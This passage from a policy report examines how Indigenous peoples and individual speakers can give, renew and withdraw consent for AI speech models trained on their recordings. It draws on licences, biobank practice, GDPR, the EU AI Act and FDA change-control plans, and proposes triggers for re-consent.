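None of these arrangements produces a people's consent, no matter how many speakers tick "yes". A council could record its decision through a similar interface, but it would also need a procedure for reaching that decision and the means to carry it out.

*Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Mackey, Calac and colleagues) describes a prototype that combines the two. Researchers at the University of California San Diego designed it with the Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led store of genetic data on a reservation in the United States. The prototype records decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

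In the planned process, members of a governing group vote on research topics. Researchers vetted by the group then submit proposals, which the members also vote on. A program gives the successful researchers access to the data under agreed terms. The researchers report back at each milestone and may continue only if a large enough majority approves. In one illustration, a researcher makes good progress, but the members end the project because they see no clear benefit to the community. The agreed terms can then require the researcher to return the data or provide proof of disposal.

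This procedure puts the burden on the researcher, because access stops unless the group renews it. A council couldn't hold a vote on every monthly update of 20 models, but it could vote twice a year and let an official suspend access in between. The prototype would allow this, since it can suspend permissions immediately and each community can set its own quorum and voting rules. Individual members can also get a vote on proposals that use their data, which they may delegate to tribal leaders or health organisations.

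So far, the partners have used the platform to choose research priorities, not to release genetic data. The governing group initially consisted of the consortium's managers, but the designers plan to add elders and other community members. Mackey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently verifies what researchers report, so members could vote to continue based on a misleading account. An AI developer's report on its own training would need an outside check for the same reason.

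The blockchain is probably the least important part. It gives members a lasting record of who decided what, but it can't delete a copy from a researcher's laptop. The consortium can refuse the next release because it holds the data, and it could do this with an ordinary database and signed minutes. ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025) describes a similar role for tribal experts in a repository where voting panels review requests for access. Tribes with their own repositories can connect to it while keeping control.

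A standing body also makes it safer for a people to give consent in general terms. The Māori data sovereignty principles reproduced in BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data* require stronger governance to balance "less defined types of consent". A people could therefore approve "speech tools for education" and let the body decide on each tool, as CHRIS's committee decides on each project.

A data trust would give such a body a firmer legal standing. Trustees would hold the recordings, or the right to license them, and would have to act in the beneficiaries' interests. Phuyal and colleagues describe how European law provides for organisations that manage people's voluntary data sharing, but these organisations work with individuals' permissions. For collective consent, the trust's founding document would have to recognise the people's own decision-making body and specify when that body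 can order the trustees to end a licence.

### Lending data and licensing models

A people can also keep its data and lend them for a limited time. Open Sovereignty Lab's *About the Playbook* proposes that tribes encrypt their data and hold the keys outside the cloud service, so that they can deny requests and cut off access as soon as they withdraw consent. In the speech case, the council might issue a key that works for 60 days, long enough for one training run. The council would then control the recordings if the developer made no unencrypted copy. The model's weights would remain after the key expired, though, so the council would also need a contract covering them or have to host the training itself.

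Some Indigenous developers plan to run AI tools locally, with nothing leaving the community's network. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes such tools for dental care, teaching and other purposes, which participants presented at a gathering in Montréal in July 2026.

The tribes of New Zealand's far north set up Te Hiku Media more than 30 years ago to promote the Māori language. It now builds speech technology and licenses others to use it. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, named after a Māori word for guardianship, covers the data, the models derived from them and the tools built from both. An API lets one program use another. Users may have access so long as their intentions align with Māori customs and values.

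Kukutai explains that outsiders must sign a legally binding agreement to use the API. They promise not to use it for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty principles. Te Hiku can therefore take legal action against a user who breaks the agreement. Where Te Hiku runs the model on its own servers, it can also cut off the user's access, which is quicker than going to court.

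The licence sets no notice period or procedure for ending access, so a user would have to find those terms in the signed agreement. The condition about intentions lets Te Hiku respond to uses that nobody predicted, but it gives a clinic that depends on the service little certainty about when access might end.

Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers a tool that processes uploaded speech, forbids users to build Māori datasets or language models with the tool. This addresses the problem of developers copying a model's abilities by training a new model on its output. Te Hiku can enforce the rule against a user who accepted the licence, if it finds out about the breach, but not against someone who never accepted the licence and came across the output online.

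Te Hiku also has a licence for Rongo, a pronunciation app that processes recordings on the user's device and doesn't collect them unless the user chooses to share. If the user shares recordings, Te Hiku Media becomes their guardian and may use them to improve its models. The licence has no procedure for taking a shared recording back. Te Hiku says its licences will evolve, which helps it protect the language against new uses but could also change the terms for people who have already shared recordings. Collective guardianship therefore needs a way for individual speakers to withdraw.

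Te Hiku's own access to other people's recordings can come with conditions. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, listed several for material supplied to the organisation. They rule out financial gain and any reuse the parties have not agreed to, and they provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use. The review could help the parties notice that a tool works badly for some speakers before they extend its use.

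In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) proposed five further licences based on Te Hiku's original. Whatever the wording, a licence is strongest when the people or its organisation also runs the model. If a user receives the weights, ending the licence makes further use a breach of contract but doesn't stop the model from running.

### Labels and provenance records

Many peoples have no contract with the institutions that hold their recordings. Local Contexts, a nonprofit registered in the Navajo Nation, runs an online hub where communities can label collections in museums, archives and research databases. The Passamaquoddy, for example, have applied labels to wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress.

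The labels share some features with a dynamic consent profile. Authorised representatives can reword, add or remove them, and websites with a live connection to the hub show the changes automatically. Downloaded or printed labels don't update. If a developer copies a collection with its labels in January, and the people's representatives withdraw permission for AI training in March, the developer's copy will not change.

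Even an up-to-date label doesn't block access. Local Contexts calls its labels "extra-legal" because they work outside existing legislation. Its *TK Community Use Only* label is for material that a community doesn't usually make public, and the template text includes a request that users respect the community's values about how the material circulates. An archive may honor this request by restricting the recordings, but a program that scrapes websites can ignore it.

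Under the hub's own terms, set out in Local Contexts' *Terms & Conditions* (2023), users grant the organisation and the public a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use data they deposit and make public there. The hub doesn't store recordings, so this mainly affects descriptions and other information that communities post. A people should still check what it publishes, since deleting a description later wouldn't cancel the licence.

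IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data* (2025), or IEEE 2890-2025, sets out how to describe where such data came from and attach that information digitally. IEEE is an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. The standard covers applications and other machines that handle data but leaves people responsible for them, according to Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process* (2025). A developer that followed it would be much more likely to find the right people to ask for consent before the next training run.

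The standard is a recommended practice, so developers don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. Good records also don't give a people the power to stop a use. Stephanie Russo Carroll, who chaired the working group that developed the standard, calls provenance a first step.

A people can make both tools enforceable by writing them into a licence. The licence could require the developer to display current labels through a live connection, keep provenance records for every version of the model and act on each change of permission within 30 days. A developer that failed to do so would lose access to the recordings and to any model the people hosted.

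## Which changes to an AI system should require re-consent?

Standing preferences could spare a speaker most of her 240 requests a year, but only if somebody can tell routine updates from the ones she would want to decide on herself. Research ethics boards, data protection authorities and product safety regulators already sort changes this way. They disagree about which changes matter, partly because only some of them are concerned with consent.

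### When researchers ask again

*Re-consenting human subjects* (Resnik, 2009) distinguishes re-consent, where participants reconsider the information and decide again, from reaffirmation, where they only confirm an earlier decision. A speaker who clicks "continue" on an annual reminder has reaffirmed her consent. To re-consent, she would need to learn what had changed and be able to decide differently.

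US research regulations never mention re-consent, as *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020) notes. It was written by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary on research with human participants. The regulations do require researchers to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. SACHRP recommends asking for consent again when new information meets this threshold, and judging significance by what a reasonable person would consider important.

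An appendix from HHS, the US health department, gives examples of changes participants need to hear about, including a new risk, a data breach, a smaller expected benefit and an extra burden. They don't need to hear that the researchers have raised the age limit for new recruits from 60 to 70. SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, also wants researchers to use the least burdensome suitable method of telling participants. Sometimes researchers have to repeat the consent process with a new form, but often a page of extra information or a conversation is enough. According to HHS's *SACHRP Recommendations*, the committee's advice isn't official policy. *Communicating New Information to Participants* (2026), from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, still links to the advice and gives the ethics board the final say on how participants are told.

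International guidelines that SACHRP quotes are stricter. They require researchers to renew consent after any substantive change in a study's conditions or procedures.

These rules mostly protect people while they are taking part. North Texas Regional Institutional Review Board's *Re-Consenting Subjects* (2010) says that US regulations don't require re-consent from people who have completed their active participation. That is reasonable for a drug trial, where most of the risk comes with the treatment. But a speaker who records training data finishes her part before the developer has trained anything. A rule for AI therefore has to depend on what the developer does with her recordings, whether or not she is still taking part.

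### A new purpose

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility depends on how closely the old and new purposes are linked, how the organisation obtained the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. The rules are stricter for an organisation that relied on consent. Under European regulators' 2020 guidelines on consent, it needs fresh consent for a new purpose unless another legal basis fits the situation better.

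Moving from transcribing speech to generating voices would be a new purpose on any ordinary reading, but there are two ways around the rule. First, the GDPR presumes that further use for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the researchers provide safeguards, so a university might be able to build a voice generator where a company could not. Second, a developer can describe the original purpose vaguely. "Improving language services" is probably too vague to be lawful, but a regulator won't decide that until somebody complains.

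Under the Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources, the written terms of access may cover "changes of intent". For example, a botanist might collect leaves to classify a plant, and a company might later want to make a drug from it. The protocol encourages states to simplify access for non-commercial research, but they must allow for that research turning commercial. A community can be the one that gives consent, which is rare among rules on re-consent.

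It is hard to say when an intention began, because researchers may drift towards a product for years before anyone admits to planning one. An agreement about an AI system would be better if it named an event that outsiders can observe, such as the first paying customer or the first contract to supply the model.

### Rules that grade changes for safety

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, policing or medical devices. The provider must first put such a system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and must do so again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

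Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer feeds it staff attendance records, adds video analysis and starts using it for promotions, the modification is probably substantial. It is less clear whether the modification is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, even though this may change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It is also unclear if the retailer uses the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews without changing the code.

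Changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A developer drafting a consent form has the same incentive to define its scope broadly.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. That regulation postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly, but that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August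 2030 regardless. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

A cruder test is already in use for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Even then, the company has to document only what it changed. The guideline isn't binding, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, computation is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), notes that the limit applies only to companies that modify another developer's model, so the original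 developer can keep training its model without it ever counting as a new model.

This test has little to do with consent, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the developer of the speech model adapts a general-purpose audio model that has one billion weights and took 10²³ operations to train. Training takes about six operations per weight for each slice of sound. At 50 slices a second, ten passes through all 1,000 hours take about 10¹⁹ operations, or one ten-thousandth of the original total. The developer could therefore use every recording and stay thousands of times below the limit.

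The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. In its guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA says the plan should describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

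A people could use this method. Its council might approve retraining for the archive on up to 250 more hours of speech, with a test on elders' voices before each release. This is more precise than consenting to "improvements", and the council would not have to vote on every update.

### Small for safety, large for consent

Transcribing a people's archive isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, so none of the four versions would need a new assessment unless somebody used the system in a listed area, such as asylum decisions. Even a safety rule that covered the speech model would sort its changes differently from a consent rule, because safety regulators assess whether a change makes harm more likely, while a person can refuse a use of her voice even if it harms nobody.

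The sale of version 3 replaces the company the speakers agreed to work with, though it changes no weights and introduces no errors. Research ethics treats this kind of change as significant. The University of Virginia's *Re-Consenting Requirements* require researchers to tell all active participants, by letter or through re-consent, when a study gets a new lead investigator, even if the procedures stay the same.

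Conversely, an update that changes how the recogniser handles drug names might need weeks of testing before a clinic could rely on it, but few speakers would object to it. A change that counts as an improvement in a safety test may also be unwelcome to the people the system is used on. For example, retraining that halves the recogniser's errors on muffled speech also makes it better at transcribing tapped telephone calls.

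As Legal 500 explains, the amended AI Act specifies what the original provider of a high-risk system must disclose to a company that takes over its responsibilities. The Act does not give the people whose recordings trained the model a similar right to information, so they need to write one into their licence.

### A 15-year-old consent at UK Biobank

Between 2006 and 2010, half a million people joined UK Biobank and agreed to let it consult their medical records over the years. Hospitals often keep tissue from biopsies as part of those records. About 15 years later, UK Biobank wanted access to that tissue for research. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes UK Biobank's discussions with the Human Tissue Authority, a regulator, about whether the original consent was enough.

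The regulator found that the consent form didn't explicitly mention tissue samples. It also considered a survey in which about half of the respondents hadn't realised that their records might include tissue. It replied that consent should prevent later uses from surprising participants, and that UK Biobank might need to ask for consent again. Contacting half a million people would have taken considerable resources.

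Thompson and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 94 participants in 2022 and 2023 to find out whether they minded, which the survey had not asked. Some had forgotten what they had agreed to, and some had never thought about stored tissue. The participants still believed they had given access to the whole record, and they didn't want another request. They cared more about whether UK Biobank chose its researchers carefully, had an ethics committee review the work and kept participants informed. One person predicted that if UK Biobank asked every time, "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK".

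The regulator's reading of the form was therefore the opposite of the participants' own understanding. Surprise at a use did not reliably mean objection to it, since people could be unaware of a use and still be happy with it.

The focus groups don't prove that the other half a million participants would agree. People who volunteer for a discussion about a biobank probably like it more than most participants do, and 90 of the 94 who took part were white. A member of UK Biobank's staff attended each session to answer questions afterwards. According to the disclosures in *The research relationship*, two of the researchers worked for UK Biobank, and three others had served on its ethics committee.

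Participants in another biobank were more concerned about larger changes. Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues interviewed 24 members of Generation Scotland about an imaginary biobank for heart research (*A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank*, 2017). Seventeen cited risk as a reason researchers should ask them before checking the biobank's data against police records, but only four did so for a study of diet and educational achievement. Others wanted to be asked if a project went beyond the original agreement, though they disagreed about which projects did. Some did not object to a company using the data but still wanted to be asked separately, because the original consent had excluded companies.

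Participants disagreed about every scenario, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that no simple formula can predict when participants will want to be asked again. This is more consistent with the UK Biobank findings than it may seem, because the stored tissue was new material for the same institution and the same broad purpose, while the police records would have added information about a different part of people's lives.

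A re-consent trigger that depends only on a form's wording can therefore fail in two ways. It may require half a million letters about a change that few people mind, or it may miss a change that people would mind, because the wording happens to cover it. For example, a licence for "language technology", read literally, covers the voice generator. Wording still has the great advantage that an outsider can check it, so it is sensible to keep the wording test and add others that don't depend on wording.

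### Seven triggers

Requests for re-consent lose participants, even when most people say yes. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015), in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, collected the results of several re-consent exercises. An American study of ageing contacted 1,340 participants about sharing their data through a federal database, and 86% agreed. An international heart study lost 13% of its members, mostly because they refused or didn't reply. If the speech project lost 14% of its 200 speakers with each request, it would lose 28 people and 140 hours of speech after the first request, and have about 127 speakers left after the third.

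Re-consent should therefore have few triggers, and both sides should be able to tell whether one applies. The figures in the table are starting points for negotiation.

| Trigger | Test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Added recordings exceed 25% of the hours in use at the last consent, or come from a new kind of source | Counts a sacred story the same as an hour of small talk |
| Capability | The system performs a task that isn't on the agreed list, or its error rate for any named group rises by more than 3 percentage points | Misses abilities that nobody tested |
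| Purpose | Someone uses the system for something that isn't on the agreed list | Misses a lot if the list is vague, and objects to trifles if it is narrow |
| Population | The operator offers or applies the system to a group or place outside the agreement | Misses heavier use on the same people |
| Operator | A different party controls the weights, the logs or decisions about use | Misses a change of owner if the company stays the same on paper |
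| New knowledge of risk | An independent reviewer finds that a reasonable speaker or council would want to know before deciding | Works only if somebody looks for risks and reports them |
| Elapsed time | Three years have passed since the last consent | Requires a request even if nothing has changed |

The capability test needs recordings that the developer has never used in training. The council could keep back ten hours of speech from different villages and age groups, and have an engineer test each new version on these recordings. If the developer chose the test recordings, it could choose easy ones.

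The developer's change log also has to cover more than the model's weights. Schnurr suggests sorting changes by whether they alter the model, the surrounding system, its safeguards, or how people oversee and control it.

New knowledge of a risk can require re-consent even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of background noise makes version 1 print names from the training recordings. The speakers consented when everyone believed the system would keep those names private, so the developer should tell them at once and let them reconsider.

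A change of population involves people who may never have consented. If the operator offers the recogniser to a neighbouring people, the neighbours need to make their own first decision about consent. The original people may also want to decide, since its recordings make the service possible, but its agreement can't replace the neighbours'.

Given what Dixon-Woods and colleagues found, no table will match everyone's expectations. An independent committee, like the one that decides on requests in CHRIS, could ask for re-consent in cases that the tests miss. It should include speakers and members nominated by the council. It shouldn't be able to waive a trigger, because that would give the developer a reason to pressure it.

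### How small updates add up

Suppose the agreement required re-consent only when a single update increased the recordings by more than 10%, and the developer added 80 hours a month. The first update would add 8% to the original 1,000 hours, and each later update would add a smaller percentage because the total would be larger. After a year, 960 of the 1,960 hours would be new, but the developer would never have had to ask for consent again.

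Errors can build up in the same way. If the recogniser's error rate for elders rose by one percentage point a month, it would go from 12% to 24% in a year without any single update exceeding a three-point limit.

A cumulative baseline prevents this. The developer compares each planned update with the version the people last agreed to, instead of last month's version. Under the 25% rule in the table, the developer would have to ask for consent again before the fourth update, which would bring the added speech to 320 hours. If the people agreed, 1,320 hours would become the new baseline, and the next request would come before the ninth update. The council would make two decisions about data that year instead of none.

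The baseline should move only when the person agrees. If a notice were enough, the developer could reset the count every month by sending an email.

Comparing versions of one system can still miss the effects of a change in another system it relies on. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide how easily to raise an alarm on the ward. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan. The ward system may then perform worse, although nobody has altered it and no change counts as substantial. If a village feeds the recogniser's transcripts into a translation program, the council should test the whole service, from the spoken sentence to the translated one.

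An expiry date on consent accounts for the combined effect of several changes, which all these measurements miss. Over three years, the developer might add 20% more recordings, connect the recogniser to a search index and double the number of users in the same villages. Each change would stay within its limit, but together they could produce a service that the people would not have approved. When the consent expires, the developer has to describe the system as it is then, much as the Expert Mechanism expects a company to seek consent for each phase of a project.

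Speakers' individual consent could last longer than the people's, perhaps six years, because each renewal request to 200 individuals may lose some only because they have moved house. A council that meets regularly can renew an agreement without losing anyone.

### The four versions again

| Change | Triggers | Each speaker | The people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2: retraining for the archive | None if data and errors stay within the limits | Notice | Notice, or re-consent if the update exceeds a limit |
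| Version 2 to 3: fine-tuning to generate voices | Capability, purpose | Re-consent | Re-consent |
| Version 3 to 4: sale to a new operator | Operator, probably purpose | Re-consent | Re-consent |
| Version 1 used on tapped calls | Purpose, population, probably operator | Re-consent | Re-consent |

If errors on elders' speech increase too much in version 2, the community should decide whether to accept the new version, because its members depend on the service. The developer doesn't need to ask each of the 200 speakers for consent again, since their recordings still serve the purpose they agreed to. Anyone who contributes new recordings has to give initial consent for them.

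The developer should ask the speakers about version 3 before it begins fine-tuning, when a refusal would require only a new training run. Version 2's weights already reflect all 200 speakers, so fine-tuning those weights would use everyone's recordings for voice generation. If 170 speakers agreed and 30 refused or didn't answer, the developer would have to start from a model trained only on the 850 hours from those who agreed.

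The buyer of version 4 has not said how it wants to use the model, so neither a speaker nor a council can evaluate those uses. The sale should wait until the buyer names them. The people might then accept a museum guide that speaks their language but refuse an automated call centre.

Re-consent can't protect everyone when the police use version 1 of the recogniser on tapped calls. The speakers and their people can refuse to let their recordings support wiretapping, but the police won't ask for consent from the villagers whose calls they secretly record. Those villagers have to rely on their people's decision about the recogniser and on surveillance law.

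### When nobody replies

Online companies often announce new terms and apply them unless users object. In May 2024 Meta began telling European users of Facebook and Instagram that, from 26 June, a new privacy policy would let it train AI models on their public posts, photographs and comments. Users who objected had to fill in a form, which at first required them to give reasons.

Meta could not legally treat silence as consent, because the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act and its introductory recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Meta instead relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if the person's interests don't outweigh its own. The person has a right to object to this use.

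The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and in June Meta paused its plans at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In July, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to suspend similar training, but it lifted the order at the end of August after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta resumed in the United Kingdom that September with a simpler form, though the British regulator said it had not approved the training. In December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify training AI in some cases, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect. Meta began training in the EU in May 2025, after improving its notices and form, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

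US regulators have focused on secrecy. In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission warned that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly and retroactively changed its terms so it could use people's data for AI training.

The European regulators obtained a year's delay, clearer notices and an easier way to object, but users were still included by default, even if they overlooked the notice. Many probably did, just as most users of the Mackenzie's Mission platform never opened its optional consent page. The objection form also covered only one person at a time, so a people had no way to object on behalf of everyone who posted in its language.

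Research participants have mixed views about treating silence as consent. Wallace and colleagues report that 90% of participants in the American ageing study thought it important that researchers had asked them about sharing their data. Forty per cent did not accept a system in which researchers would go ahead unless participants opted out, and 67% did not accept simply being notified. In Norway, only 1.9% of 61,426 people withdrew after a health study contacted them about adding genetic research, but we can't tell from the withdrawals how many of the rest were content and how many never opened the letter.

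SACHRP accepts that participants who keep attending a study after hearing new information may be showing that they still consent. A speaker whose recording sessions ended years ago has no appointments to keep, so the developer can't tell from her silence whether she still consents. A villager may keep using the recogniser after a notice because she has no other way to search the archive, so her continued use doesn't necessarily show consent.

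If a change meets none of the triggers, the existing consent covers it and the speaker doesn't need to reply. If a change does meet one and she doesn't reply, the scope of her consent should stay the same. Version 1 can keep using her recordings to transcribe the archive, but the developer can't use them for version 3.

The same rule should apply to a council, which may be silent because it is waiting for an assembly that meets twice a year. A developer that sets a 30-day deadline and then proceeds without an answer has not allowed for the people's own way of deciding. If consent expires before the council decides, the agreement could let the clinic's transcription continue for another six months, but retraining should stop on the expiry date.

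## What happens to work already done when consent is withdrawn?

When consent to the speech project ends, the developer can cancel the next round of training. But version 1 still exists, the archive has thousands of transcripts from it, and a buyer may be running version 4. Under the usual rule in research ethics and data protection law, withdrawal stops future use but leaves past use lawful. Biobanks can apply this rule to a blood sample fairly easily. A trained model is harder to classify because its training is over but it produces something new each time someone runs it.

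### Where the usual answer comes from

The Nuremberg Code dealt with experiments on people's bodies. When a subject ended an experiment, the researchers had to stop and usually had little else to settle. Melham and colleagues describe later guidelines that extended the right to stored samples and data. In 2002 CIOMS, an international council of medical research organisations, recognised a right to have stored material destroyed. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration on genetic data, researchers should handle a person's samples and data as she wishes after she withdraws.

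Melham and colleagues think this may have been the "high watermark" of withdrawal. The 2009 CIOMS guidelines for epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, required researchers to stop collecting new data about anyone who withdrew, but let them decide whether to remove the data they already held. If they didn't intend to remove it, they had to say so at the start.

The retreat had a practical reason: once a biobank has shared data or merged them into a summary, it may be impossible to find and remove one person's contribution. There is also concern for people who relied on the consent. When a participant withdraws from HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, it deletes her data and destroys her samples, but lets ongoing projects keep their de-identified copies so that its research partners can be sure of finishing them.

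The practical reason is weaker when one developer holds the only copy of an AI model. The developer can't easily remove one speaker's influence from the weights, but it can switch off the whole model. To keep the model running, the developer has to argue that other people's reliance on it justifies doing so.

### Three levels of withdrawal

UK Biobank and Sweden's LifeGene let participants choose how far to withdraw. Each level in the table includes the restrictions of the level above it.

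| Level | What UK Biobank stops doing | What it may still do | Equivalent for a speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Contacting the participant | Use her samples and data, and collect more from her medical records | She gets no more notices, but her five hours of speech stay in use |
| No further access | Collecting new data from her records | Use what it already has | The developer collects no new recordings of her |
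| No further use | Supplying her samples and data to researchers | Keep completed analyses and an administrative record | The developer leaves her five hours out of every later training run |

At the last level of withdrawal, UK Biobank also destroys the participant's samples, but it warns people that it may not be able to trace every remnant of them it has sent out. LifeGene keeps a minimal record of people who have left, partly so that it doesn't contact them again. The developer would need a similar record, or it might later acquire the same speaker's recordings from another archive and train on them.

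A speaker who has chosen the mildest level, turning off all contact, won't hear about it if the system changes and the developer wants to generate voices. Her choice should therefore count as a refusal of any use that would need re-consent.

None of these levels affects a model the developer has already trained. An agreement about AI needs another level, "no further running", at which the developer also stops operating models trained on the recordings. The people, as a group, could reasonably ask for this when they withdraw. Whether each speaker should also have this power depends on how we classify a trained model.

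The agreement also has to define work in progress. CARTaGENE, a Canadian biobank, doesn't remove a participant's data from current studies, and HUNT has a similar exception. A study of heart disease eventually ends, but a developer that retrains every month could describe all its versions as one ongoing project and never remove anything. Each training run should count as a separate use. If a speaker withdrew on 10 May, their data would then be left out of the June run, even if the developer was allowed to finish a run it had already started.

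Melham and colleagues note that withdrawal from these biobanks is irreversible, and they would like participants to be able to return to an earlier level of participation. A developer could easily restore recordings it has set aside, but not those it has destroyed. Speakers should be able to choose whether their recordings are set aside or destroyed.

### Withdrawal and erasure in EU law

Article 7 of the EU's GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, allows a person to withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and the organisation must tell the person this before they consent.

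An organisation can't keep data just because it processed them lawfully before the person withdrew consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) restates the consequences of withdrawal in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The organisation must stop the processing that relied on consent. Unless another legal basis justifies keeping the data, it must also delete or anonymise them and confirm to the person that it has erased them.

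According to the EDPB, researchers can refuse to erase data only if they have suitable safeguards and can show that erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A university with 1,000 hours of speech would struggle to show this for one speaker's five hours. It might succeed if she were the last speaker of a dialect, although she might then have the strongest personal reasons for wanting the recordings back.

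The GDPR requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to inform other organisations using the data. In the speech case, the seller should tell the buyer of version 4 about a speaker's withdrawal if the weights contain her personal data.

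The expiry of consent can have a milder effect than its withdrawal. In one of the EDPB's examples, university hospitals make patients' data available for research under a five-year consent. After five years, the hospitals add no new data unless the patient agrees again, but researchers may use the earlier data for a longer, specified period. An agreement with an AI developer should therefore state whether expiry ends only new collection and training or also the use of existing models.

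### A weak right?

In *Right to withdraw consent from biobank research* (2025), the philosopher Emmi Kaaya thinks that withdrawal from European biobanks is largely, in the words of the subtitle, "a weak right wrapped in empty promises". *The Ethics of Informed Consent in Open Science* (Kaaya, 2025) explains that a biobank may need a participant's ethical consent to use her samples but rely on the public interest as its legal basis for processing her data. If she withdraws, she leaves the study, but this doesn't by itself stop the biobank from processing her data.

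Consent may give people limited control even when it is the legal basis for using their data, because national law can provide another basis. Estonian law permits some research on personal data without consent and lets researchers restrict several of a participant's other rights where these would impede the research. A separate statute makes the Estonian Biobank the owner of the samples and data people donate. Germany also allows some research on sensitive data without consent.

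Kaaya then examined what biobanks tell participants, using one consent document from Finland and one from Germany. She asked both what an ordinary reader would infer from the wording and whether each statement was consistent with the law. The German document implied that the biobank would delete or anonymise all of a participant's personal data. The Finnish one confused withdrawal with the separate right to object, and promised to remove all health-related data. She found that neither law nor practice supported these assurances. Two documents can't show how common the problem is, and she presents them only as illustrations.

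However, Nicosia points out in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised* that the EDPB has said organisations may not ask for consent while planning to switch to another legal basis if the person withdraws. This limits the problem Kaaya describes but doesn't remove it, because a biobank can rely openly on a public-interest law from the beginning.

Nicosia, a data protection consultant, also asks whether consent is valid if the organisation knows that withdrawal will achieve little. In Nicosia's example, an employee lets her company use her photograph in its marketing and later withdraws her consent. The company removes the photograph from its online channels within 24 hours, but it has already distributed thousands of printed brochures in several countries. It knew this would happen when it ordered the brochures. Nicosia knows of no guidance or regulator's decision that settles whether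 the employee's consent was valid.

Publishing a model's weights is much like distributing the brochures, except that other people can build on the weights. Before speakers record, a developer that intends to publish should tell them that withdrawal won't recover published copies. Nicosia thinks this warning meets the requirement to inform people but doesn't solve the underlying problem. A speaker who accepts the warning has still agreed to something she can't stop, so publication should have its own question on the consent form.

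### Consent withdrawn and consent never valid

A speaker might ask a developer to delete the model because she has changed her mind or because the developer deceived her. If she changed her mind, the developer had permission when it trained the model and may have spent money in good faith, so the only question is what it may do from now on. If the developer deceived her, it never had permission, so a remedy can also deal with the past and take away what the developer gained.

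Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a regulator that finds an AI model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, temporarily restrict processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the amount of data, whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible, and whether the developer could correct the infringement by retraining the model.

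Whether unlawful training also makes later use of the model unlawful depends on what the model contains and who runs it. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

- **The same developer runs a model that retains personal data.** Regulators must decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects later use.
- **Another company runs such a model.** Regulators should consider whether the company checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement.
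- **The model is anonymous.** If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, and the earlier infringement shouldn't affect that operation. Regulators can still act against the unlawful training.

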